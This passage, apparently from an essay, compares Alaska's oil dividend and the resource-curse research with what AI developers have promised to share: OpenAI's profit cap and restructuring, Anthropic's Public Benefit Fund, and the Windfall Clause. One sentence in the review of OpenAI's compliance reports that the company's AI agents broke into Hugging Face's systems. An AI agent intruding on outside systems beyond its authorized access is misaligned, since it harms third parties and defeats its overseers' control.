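| 2017 | about $2,350 | $1,100 | 47% |
| 2024 | about $3,640 | $1,702 | 47% |
| 2025 | about $3,900 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | about $3,650 | $1,200 | 33% |

The 2024 and 2026 payments include one-time energy relief, which was $200 in 2026 according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest in the program's history.

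In 2026 each person received $1,200 instead of the full $3,650, a shortfall of $2,450, or $9,800 for a family of four. The Legislative Finance Division's *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* puts the cost of full dividends at $2,379 million. The $1,000 dividend cost $674 million, so the state kept about $1.7 billion before the energy payment.

The fund grew from $61 billion in 2017 to almost $92 billion in 2026. This growth did not make the promised dividends any cheaper, because the formula set them as a share of the fund's earnings rather than a fixed sum. Meanwhile, the state had come to rely on those earnings. Under a rule that took effect in fiscal 2019, a percentage of the fund's market value goes into the general budget each year to pay for both services and dividends. Full dividends would take about 60% of the $4.0 billion transfer due in fiscal 2027.

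Residents therefore got back much of what they lost in dividends as schools, health care and other services, which would not happen if a company kept the money. Even so, spending on state agencies fell by 16.6% after inflation between fiscal 2015 and 2026, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *Alaska Budget Update* (2026).

When oil money ran short, the legislature cut the dividend, though it could have taxed income instead. Alaska is the only state without a broad statewide tax, and a 3% income tax would raise up to about $1 billion a year. A household with an income of $30,000 would pay $900, and one with $300,000 would pay $9,000. Cutting the dividend takes the same amount from every person, so it most hurts people with little other income. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska, called cutting the dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed".

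Alaskans kept the vote throughout. Since 2017, applying for the dividend has also registered adults to vote unless they opt out. In 2018 Alaskans elected Dunleavy, who had campaigned for the full formula amount, but they also elected legislators who rejected it in each of his budgets. Many voters presumably wanted both the dividend and public services, but not the taxes to pay for both.

Voting still seems to have helped protect the dividend, which Alaska has cut deeply for a decade but not abolished. Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) points out that dividends have been larger in election years. They averaged $2,062 in 2022, 2024 and 2026, compared with $1,142 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Three pairs of years are thin evidence, and high oil prices help to explain the $3,284 paid in 2022. But an early House draft of the 2026 budget contained no dividend,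 and that draft did not become law.

The provisions Alaskans put in the constitution before the oil money arrived have held. The Alaska Legislature's *SJR 1* proposed adding the dividend formula to the constitution in 2015–16, when the state was already short of money, and it failed. The fund's trustees now want an amendment that would protect 95% of the fund, but the legislature would still decide how much of the yearly payout goes to residents.

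### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Alaska had courts, elections and a federal government above it before it had much oil. Elsewhere, oil money has often gone to rulers whom nobody could vote out. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and religion. Ross proposed that oil lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, that it pays for police and soldiers, and that it makes a country richer without the changes in education and work that usually lead people to demand a say in government. He found some evidence for all three explanations.

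Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that many oil producers were authoritarian before they had oil, so comparing them with other countries proves little. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. If oil keeps dictators in power, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises, or at least democratize more slowly than similar countries without oil. They found no such general pattern, and in some of their tests oil was associated with more democracy.

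Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalized the industry and took the money. An average over two centuries hides this change. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to differ between periods, they found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980. The theory would predict this, since oil frees a ruler from needing taxpayers only once the ruler collects the revenue.

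In a second attempt to reconcile the findings, David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark (2014) examined autocracies and democracies separately, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived.

Menaldo continued the argument in *The Institutions Curse* (2016), contending that weak governments turn to oil because they cannot collect taxes, so bad government causes dependence on oil and not the reverse. That probably explains part of the pattern, but it is harder to reconcile with Kevin Tsui's 2011 study of the size of oil discoveries, which depends more on geology than on policy. Tsui estimated that finding 100 billion barrels left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below trend thirty years later, though very few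 countries have found that much. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil money helps whoever already holds power to keep it.

A democratic government can still spend oil money badly. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) studied Brazilian towns that received extra revenue from nearby oil production. The towns reported spending much more on housing, schools and health, but residents saw far smaller improvements than the reported spending implied, and in some cases none. Autocracies vary too, as the earlier contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea showed.

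### Norway, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Norway had elected governments answerable to parliament from 1884, and all adults could vote by 1913. In 1963, six years before the first big oil discovery, it declared that the state owned any resources under its part of the continental shelf. Companies that wanted to drill therefore had to accept the state's terms, which now include a 78% tax on their profits.

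Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Under a guideline from 2001, it aims to spend no more than the fund's expected real return, which it now estimates at 3% a year. Any parliamentary majority could drop the guideline, which is not in the constitution, but successive governments have broadly kept to it. Norwegians receive their share as public services and pensions rather than a dividend, and they still pay high taxes. Norway is good evidence for settling ownership early, but it offers little evidence about how governments treat people they no longer need, because its government still depends on its citizens' work.

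Saudi Arabia has no elected national legislature and no income tax on citizens' wages. In February and March 2011, after protesters brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. The plan included 60,000 new posts in the interior ministry, which runs the police. After oil prices fell, the government cut public employees' allowances in September 2016, then restored them seven months later. It introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, after oil prices collapsed again.

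The king may have sincerely wanted to help, but the date of the announcement suggests he also feared unrest. That matches Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a threatened elite hands out money while the danger lasts. Saudis could not vote to make the handouts permanent.

Qatar is the hardest case for the view that people get a share only while someone needs their labor. Citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population, and foreigners do nearly all the work in private companies. Yet the state gives citizens free health care, help with housing and well-paid government jobs, while the foreigners, without whom the economy would stop, get only wages and can be sent home. Citizens have kept these benefits even though the economy needs little of their labor and they cannot vote their rulers out. Citizens elected two thirds of an advisory council in 2021, but a referendum in 2024 ended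 those elections.

Qatar's rulers do need citizens' loyalty, and they recruit officials and officers from among them. Generosity also costs the rulers little when the gas income is huge and the citizens are few. This supports the argument that growth can make sharing easy, at least where the payer can keep the group of beneficiaries small, as Qatar has by granting citizenship to very few of the people who work there.

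### What oil states still need from people

Every oil state still needs some people. In late 1978, striking workers in Iran cut oil production severely enough to help bring down the Shah. They were a small part of the workforce, but they controlled the country's main source of income. Fully automated production would remove that leverage, so even the Gulf monarchies may be too hopeful a comparison.

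Oil governments also have reasons to keep residents content that companies lack. They have borders to defend, neighbors who might exploit discontent, and foreign allies whose protection they need, and they cannot easily move away from their citizens. Citizens can appeal to nationality, religion or a constitution, and in Alaska and Norway they can remove the government. Most of the people an AI company promises to benefit have no such relationship with it.

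A worldwide dividend would also have to reach far more people. In 2026, Alaska struggled to pay $1,000 each to a little over 600,000 people, even with a $92 billion fund. The same payment to eight billion people would cost $8 trillion a year.

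## What AI developers have promised and what they have done

Alaska's dividend had a formula, so residents could work out how much the state had withheld. Few AI developers have promised anything that outsiders could check in this way. The table lists the most specific promises, with Google DeepMind's mission statement for comparison.

| Who promised | For whom | How much | When it is due | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
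|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, profit cap (2019–2025) | The OpenAI nonprofit, on humanity's behalf | All profit above investors' caps | Once investors had reached their caps | OpenAI, with the nonprofit's consent | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| OpenAI, shares (since 2025) | The same charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation | 26% of the company, plus a warrant for more | Shares already transferred; warrant after 15 years, if the share price has risen more than tenfold | The Foundation's board, which owns the shares | The same officials |
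| OpenAI Foundation, grant program (2025) | Health research and "AI resilience" | $25 billion | No date | The Foundation's board | The same officials could act against misuse of the money, but probably not over this figure |
| Anthropic, Public Benefit Fund (2026) | Not yet chosen | 5% of shares, perhaps more later | After stockholders approve | Anthropic's board | Stockholders at most |
| Anthropic's co-founders | Causes they choose | 80% of their wealth | No date | Each founder | As a rule, nobody |
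| Google DeepMind | Humanity | No amount | No date | Google | Nobody |

Google DeepMind has given scientists free access to AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, but it has not promised the public any part of its profits. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. xAI had dropped that status by May 2024.

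### OpenAI's Charter and profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to use any influence it had over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This promise therefore covered almost exactly the situation in which most people's labor would lose its value, but it didn't specify how much OpenAI would share.

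In 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. For example, a first investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share would otherwise have been $5 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $4 billion.

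With caps that high, the nonprofit would get very little unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, in which case the nonprofit would get most of the money. OpenAI made this promise when it had hardly any revenue, so it gave up little. In 2023 it reportedly weakened the promise by letting the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would become about 620 times after ten years.

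### Why OpenAI removed the cap

By late 2024, investors were making their funding of OpenAI conditional on a new structure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A round led by the Japanese company SoftBank in March 2025 was worth up to $40 billion, but only $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

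OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have turned the business into an ordinary public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit to run charitable projects, with no control over the business. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control but the caps on investors' profits would still be removed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors.

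The prospect that competition will keep profits down is a weak argument for removing the caps, because investors who never reach their caps lose nothing by having them. A better argument is that investors were paying for the chance that OpenAI would become enormously profitable, the only case in which the caps matter, and rivals could offer them that chance without a cap. OpenAI made a similar point in its statement on its nonprofit and public benefit corporation, saying the change would let it raise the capital its mission required.

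OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%. Microsoft gave something up too, since it previously had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later on set terms. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year.

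### Did the charity receive fair value?

Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the company's profit interests and gave them up for far too little. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Half would have been worth $250 billion at the $500 billion valuation that the 26% stake implies.

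The answer depends mostly on how likely enormous profits seem. Suppose the old terms gave the charity 2% of the first $1 trillion of value and all of the value above that. The 2% comes from press reports in 2023, but the $1 trillion is hypothetical because OpenAI has not disclosed the total of its profit caps.

| Total value to divide | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
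|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,020 billion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9,020 billion | $2,600 billion, plus the warrant |

The charity does better with shares than under the old terms if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much worse if it becomes something larger. On these assumptions, the two arrangements are worth the same to the charity if OpenAI is worth about $1.3 trillion. Leaving out the warrant, if the only possible outcomes were $0.5 trillion and $10 trillion, the old terms would have been worth more as long as the chance of the larger outcome was above about 2%. The public loses most from the exchange in the outcomes where AI is most likely to have replaced human work.

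OpenAI's defenders can reply that the company might never have become so valuable without the investors' money, and that the charity gained resources it could use immediately. The Foundation would also recover some of the loss through the warrant. In its accounts for the end of 2025, it valued its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion and its existing shares at $140.2 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But OpenAI has not published the warrant's full terms, so outsiders cannot calculate what it would pay at $10 trillion.

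Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, objects to the warrant for another reason. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that a reward for tenfold growth gives the charity a motive to favor speed when the public might need caution.

The way the two sides agreed on the price is also open to criticism. All but one of the nonprofit's directors would also sit on the board of the new company, so they may not have bargained very hard with it. Independent financial advisers did help the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously.

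### What the attorneys general obtained

As a charity incorporated in Delaware and operating in California, OpenAI needed both states' attorneys general not to object. They obtained 20 concessions, including these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- Directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.
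- A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of an AI model.
- OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- OpenAI must keep its headquarters in California and give 21 days' notice before moving them out of the state.

The charity's share also grew during the negotiations. In January 2025 the reported figure was about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the later valuation of $500 billion, those percentages would have been worth about $45–95 billion, so the final stake was worth at least $35 billion more. The attorneys general were not solely responsible for the increase. In February 2025 a group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which made a price of $30 billion hard to defend.

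None of the published terms sets how much the Foundation must give away or by when. The attorneys general did far more to protect the public's say over safety than to protect its claim to a share of the money.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September. It judged that OpenAI was meeting five of the 20 terms and presumed it was meeting eight more, mainly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated one as partly met, one as uncertain and three as potentially breached, and the deadlines for the other two had not passed. The most serious potential breach was of the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the coalition doubted that a company putting safety first would have let this happen.

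The coalition criticizes OpenAI but also reported evidence in the company's favor. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified that the committee had formally asked for delays to two model releases and met no resistance.

One of the open deadlines was for appointing a second director who would serve only the Foundation. OpenAI met it about six weeks early, appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board. The other deadline was for the first annual report on the mission, which had not appeared when the coalition published its review. The first year ended in late October.

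Kolter was testifying in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to the public. Ordinary beneficiaries, who are not founders and cannot afford a billionaire's lawyers, would have an even harder time in court.

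### What the Foundation has paid out

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with assets of $167 billion, more than any other American charity. It gave about $41 million to over 200 organizations that year. That was about 0.025% of its year-end assets, but it had held its new shares for only two months.

Spending has since grown. By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, but at that rate it would have to spend more than $8 billion a year. It may have trouble selling shares quickly before OpenAI goes public, which could explain some of the gap.

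Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced the $25 billion program in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The program will initially pay for health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. At $1 billion a year, it would last 25 years. The Foundation has since added grants for communities and for work on jobs and the economy.

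These grants could do a great deal of good. A cure for a disease might help people who have no income and no bargaining power. But a grant to a laboratory does not replace anyone's wages, and the Foundation has not promised to replace them. It also could not do so on a large scale. If it sold everything it owned at the end of 2025 and divided the money equally among eight billion people, each would get a single payment of about $21.

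Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the Foundation may pay for things the company would otherwise have bought itself. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their partnerships out of company funds. If the company would have contributed anyway, the Foundation's grant helped the company's shareholders more than it helped workers.

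### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made its most specific promise when it was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18, it committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If these rises compound, a tenfold increase in value would include five full rises, and the board could raise the fund's stake to 15%.

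The public's share would grow as Anthropic did, which is the reverse of what happened at OpenAI. The weakness is that Anthropic's directors would have to decide at each step to give up more, whereas OpenAI's cap would have sent money to the charity automatically.

The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations". Such distributions would be closer to paying people who have lost their jobs than anything in OpenAI's program. But as sole owner, Anthropic could normally rewrite the fund's rules, and no attorney general would supervise the fund as a charity. Other shareholders lose nothing until money or shares leave the group.

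Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not yet said who would oversee the fund or who would benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The company said the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit. The earlier pledges include employees' promises to donate shares and Anthropic's promise to match those donations.

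Anthropic's co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Commits 5% of its Stock to a New 'Public Benefit' Fund* (2026). This is far more than wealthy people usually promise, and it should reduce what the founders gain by breaking the company's promises, since most of the extra money would go to causes. They can still choose which causes to fund and when, and a founder who changes their mind would probably face only embarrassment.

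Anthropic has an unusual safeguard in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are independent of management and hold no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote. Outside investors therefore cannot simply vote in a board that would abandon the fund. But the trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no say in who serves.

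The same prospectus that describes the Trust lists roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that was due within a year. Anthropic's suppliers can enforce their contracts, so if money ran short, the company would have to pay them first. It could cut the public's share without breaking any contract.

Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, points out that Anthropic made the pledge before a record share sale and while public opinion of AI was getting worse. The timing gave Anthropic a commercial reason to be generous in October 2026, which doesn't make the pledge insincere, but Anthropic may not always have such a reason.

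### Asking governments to compel sharing

Developers have also asked governments to require the whole industry to share its gains. This differs from promising to pay, because a company can support a tax on AI profits for years without paying anything if no legislature imposes it. Such support may still matter, because it makes lobbying against the tax later more awkward for the company.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth from AI. It suggests that governments and AI companies work out together how to finance the fund, but OpenAI offers no particular sum and describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI did offer money for research on the ideas, in grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

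Reports emerged in July that OpenAI had made a more concrete proposal, under which several AI companies would each give the US government 5% of their shares. By September this was still a proposal, and OpenAI had not said whether it would issue new shares or hand over existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. At the valuation then used for the Foundation's stake, 5% of OpenAI would have been worth nearly $40 billion, or a little over $110 for each American.

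Who bears the loss depends on where the shares come from. Issuing new shares would reduce every owner's stake slightly. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5%, it would lose almost a fifth of its holding, while Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing. Money set aside for humanity would then have gone to one government. As a part-owner, that government would also have a financial interest in the success of companies it is supposed to regulate.

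In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of an economy stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he wrote, many people will probably need long-term income support, which governments could finance by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's accompanying framework, sets out what the United States should do at three levels of unemployment:

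- At about 5%, it would let more people have publicly supported investment accounts, which could hold stakes in AI companies, and would help workers retrain or accept lower-paid jobs.
- At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and help people pay for basic needs.
- At unprecedented levels, it would look for new taxes and consider a basic income, a public wealth fund or other ways of sharing ownership. Anthropic says it is less certain about this level.

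Anthropic promised $350 million of its own money alongside these proposals, with $200 million going to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers. It also conceded that "voluntary action isn't a substitute for a government response". The concession is to its credit, but it is also a reason not to rely on the company's own fund. The proposals are least definite for the case in which people would need them most, and in that case unemployed workers may have less influence over whether Congress adopts them.

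### How developers have kept other voluntary commitments

Nobody can yet measure whether AI developers will share large profits from AI, but researchers have measured how well developers kept some earlier promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 16. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) graded each company's public disclosures against a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments.

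The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need in order to copy a trained model. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would get a zero. Some companies probably behaved better than their scores suggest. None of the eight commitments was about sharing profits, which would cost more than publishing a safety test. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies treat vague promises when no one inspects them than of whether a company would pay out billions.

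In July 2023 OpenAI also voluntarily promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team had never received anything close to this, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. The team's members could not make OpenAI keep the promise, even though they were its own employees and rivals badly wanted their skills.

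Two OpenAI safety documents suggest that a company promises less when it can be penalized for breaking its word. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework includes working with outside evaluators and stopping development if a model reaches certain dangerous abilities. In May 2026 the company published a second document to comply with California and European law, and violating it can bring penalties in California. Not For Private Gain found the second document narrower and weaker. On outside evaluation, for example, OpenAI promises in it only that it "may solicit and obtain input". Companies seem likely to promise less of their profits, too, when the promise can be enforced.

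### Who could make OpenAI change its terms

OpenAI dropped the profit cap while most people still had jobs and all its employees could walk out, so the loss of workers' bargaining power cannot explain the decision. Investors could withhold money that OpenAI needed, while the charity's future beneficiaries had nothing to withhold. In the terms of the repeated game, OpenAI had more to lose by keeping the cap than by abandoning it, long before any profit reached the cap.

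The attorneys general also had bargaining power, because they could take OpenAI to court, which might have delayed the restructuring past the investors' deadlines. They had this power because OpenAI's founders had chosen to set up a charity in 2015. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company with a generous mission statement, the two officials would have had little ground for demanding anything. They answer to voters in only two American states, although the promise was to all of humanity.

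It is hard to say whether such promises would be more or less likely to last once AI could do most work. A developer rich enough to finance itself would no longer have to satisfy investors who dislike sharing, so the pressure that ended the cap might fade. But it would also have less to fear from a delayed share sale, and that fear gave the attorneys general part of their leverage.

The new arrangement has one advantage over the old one, which is that the Foundation already owns its 26% and doesn't depend on the company keeping a promise. Fearon's rising state could make its promise credible by giving away some of its future strength in advance, and OpenAI has done something like this by transferring shares. But the Foundation's directors must be willing to use those shares for the public when that hurts the company, and most of them also serve the company.

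## Contracts that would bind a developer to share: the Windfall Clause

OpenAI could drop its profit cap because the nonprofit that stood to gain from the cap agreed to give it up. A developer that wanted to bind itself more firmly could sign a contract with an independent organization, which could then sue to enforce it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) works out what such a contract might contain. The company would agree, years ahead, to give away part of its profits if they ever became very large relative to the world economy. The other party to the contract, called the distributor, would receive the money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the reference page *Windfall Clause*.

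### What the company would owe

The payment depends on the company's pre-tax profits as a share of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The illustrative rates work like income tax brackets:

| Part of the company's profits, measured against world output | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

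If world output were $100 trillion, a little below its present level, a company whose profits equaled 2% of it would earn $2 trillion. The company would give away nothing from the first $100 billion, $9 billion from the next $900 billion and $200 billion from the last $1 trillion, for a total of $209 billion, or about 10% of its profits.

That would be $26 each if divided equally among eight billion people. If profits reached 10% of world output, the payment would be about $1.8 trillion, or $226 each. Neither sum would replace anyone's wages. O'Keefe and colleagues kept the rates moderate so that signatories could still compete, and they expected governments to do more.

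OpenAI would owe nothing today. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. Even if all that revenue had been profit, a year at the same rate would bring in $40 billion, which is less than 0.1% of world output (more than $100 billion).

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is closer to paying. Its pre-tax profit for 2024 was about $120 billion, slightly more than 0.1% of world output, and came mostly from advertising. Under these brackets it would have owed 1% of the excess, probably less than $100 million. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of the profit at which the 20% rate would apply.

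The small early payments have a legal purpose. A company that has been paying for years will find it hard to argue that it never meant the contract to be binding.

### Why a company might sign early

A promise to pay in an unlikely future costs little today. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounting those payments by 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they estimate that the promise costs about $650 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

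In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers and win customers, and governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize it. It would get these benefits immediately, decades before it had to pay.

Signing costs the company more as a windfall becomes more likely. With a 50% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the same method puts the cost at about $850 billion. If the forecasters who expect AI to automate most white-collar work within a few years are right, the leading developers may already be too late to sign cheaply.

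The low initial cost also matters under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies because they are incorporated there. Directors can give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable, and judges have used the tax deduction limit, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A windfall payment could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but that didn't make the original grant unreasonable. Shareholders would also normally have to sue within three years of the signing, probably long before any windfall.

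English judges interfere even less with directors' decisions, according to *England & Wales & Windfalls*. Its author, then a law student, planned to examine the clause under seven legal systems but shelved the project in 2023. The analysis is careful, but no court has tested its conclusions or those of O'Keefe's group.

### Turning a gift into a contract

Courts in England and the United States usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. American judges are lenient about pledges to charity. California and New York still require that someone has acted because of the pledge, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up an organization to distribute the money would meet that requirement.

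In England, a small payment or service from the distributor would count as consideration, even if it were worth far less than the company's promise. The company could also sign a deed, a formal document that binds it without consideration. But English judges will not order a company to carry out a deed if it received nothing in return, so the distributor should give something anyway.

### What a court would award

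If the company earns a windfall and refuses to pay, the distributor can point to the company's accounts and claim the sum due. A breach before the windfall is much harder to remedy. Suppose the company sells its best AI system to an outsider before anyone has made money from it. An English court would have to estimate what the distributor's chance of future payments was worth, and it would award nothing if it considered that chance "remote speculation". The distributor could also recover only losses that both sides could have thought reasonably likely when they signed.

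The low odds that made signing cheap therefore also make the damages small. The contract could leave the valuation to a panel of experts, but the company would want skeptics on the panel and would know more about its own technology than any panel member.

The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. English judges normally refuse this if money would be adequate compensation, as it may well be when the promise was to pay money. They are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique, so they would be more likely to enforce a promise of special shares that nobody can buy on the market. They will not usually make the company break a contract with an outsider who bought the technology in good faith.

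Even a company that expected to lose in court might refuse to pay, because damages normally give the winner only what it was owed. Suppose a company owes $209 billion, has a 90% chance of losing and would spend $1 billion on lawyers. Refusing would cost it about $189 billion on average, about $20 billion less than paying, before interest and any harm to its reputation.

The rule against penalties is an obstacle to the obvious remedy, which is to double the bill for a company that refuses to pay. English courts will not enforce a charge for breaking a contract if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract kept. The rule does not affect the 20% rate itself, which is the payment the company agreed to make. The law student also considered having both parties declare in the contract that a windfall was not remote speculation, but thought a court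 would probably treat that as a penalty too. *England & Wales & Windfalls* calls the available remedies "totally inadequate to prevent a determined Developer from breaking its promises".

### Moving the profits elsewhere

A company could try to book its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed. The contract can prevent this fairly easily by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits.

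Selling the technology is a more serious problem. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the company. This works if the price reflects what the technology will earn. But a large shareholder who privately expects a breakthrough could arrange a cheap sale to a company that hasn't signed. The buyer would pay in its own shares, which would go straight to the seller's owners. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the technology had been worth and that both companies had acted in bad faith.

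A company could also reduce what it owes by splitting up. If the company that earned 2% of world output became four independent companies earning 0.5% each, each would owe $4 billion. The total would fall from $209 billion to $16 billion, even though the same people would own the same businesses.

A developer could avoid the clause more easily by spending the money than by paying it out early as dividends, since dividends do not reduce profits and Delaware companies must allow for their debts before paying any. A developer that put all its revenue into research and new data centers could report little profit for years while becoming extremely valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's stock market value instead, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe billions while losing money.

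American law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, which would help against unforeseen tricks. English judges have traditionally been reluctant to imply one. The law student therefore recommends that the contract state its purpose at the beginning and list specific forbidden acts, such as transferring technology in return for shares without warning the distributor.

### Amendment and insolvency

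The clause's intended beneficiaries are not parties to it, so the company and the distributor could agree to weaken it without their consent. A distributor that had received nothing for twenty years might accept $1 billion now in return for halving the rates. If the distributor were a charity, its directors would have to show that the deal served the charity's purpose, and an attorney general could object.

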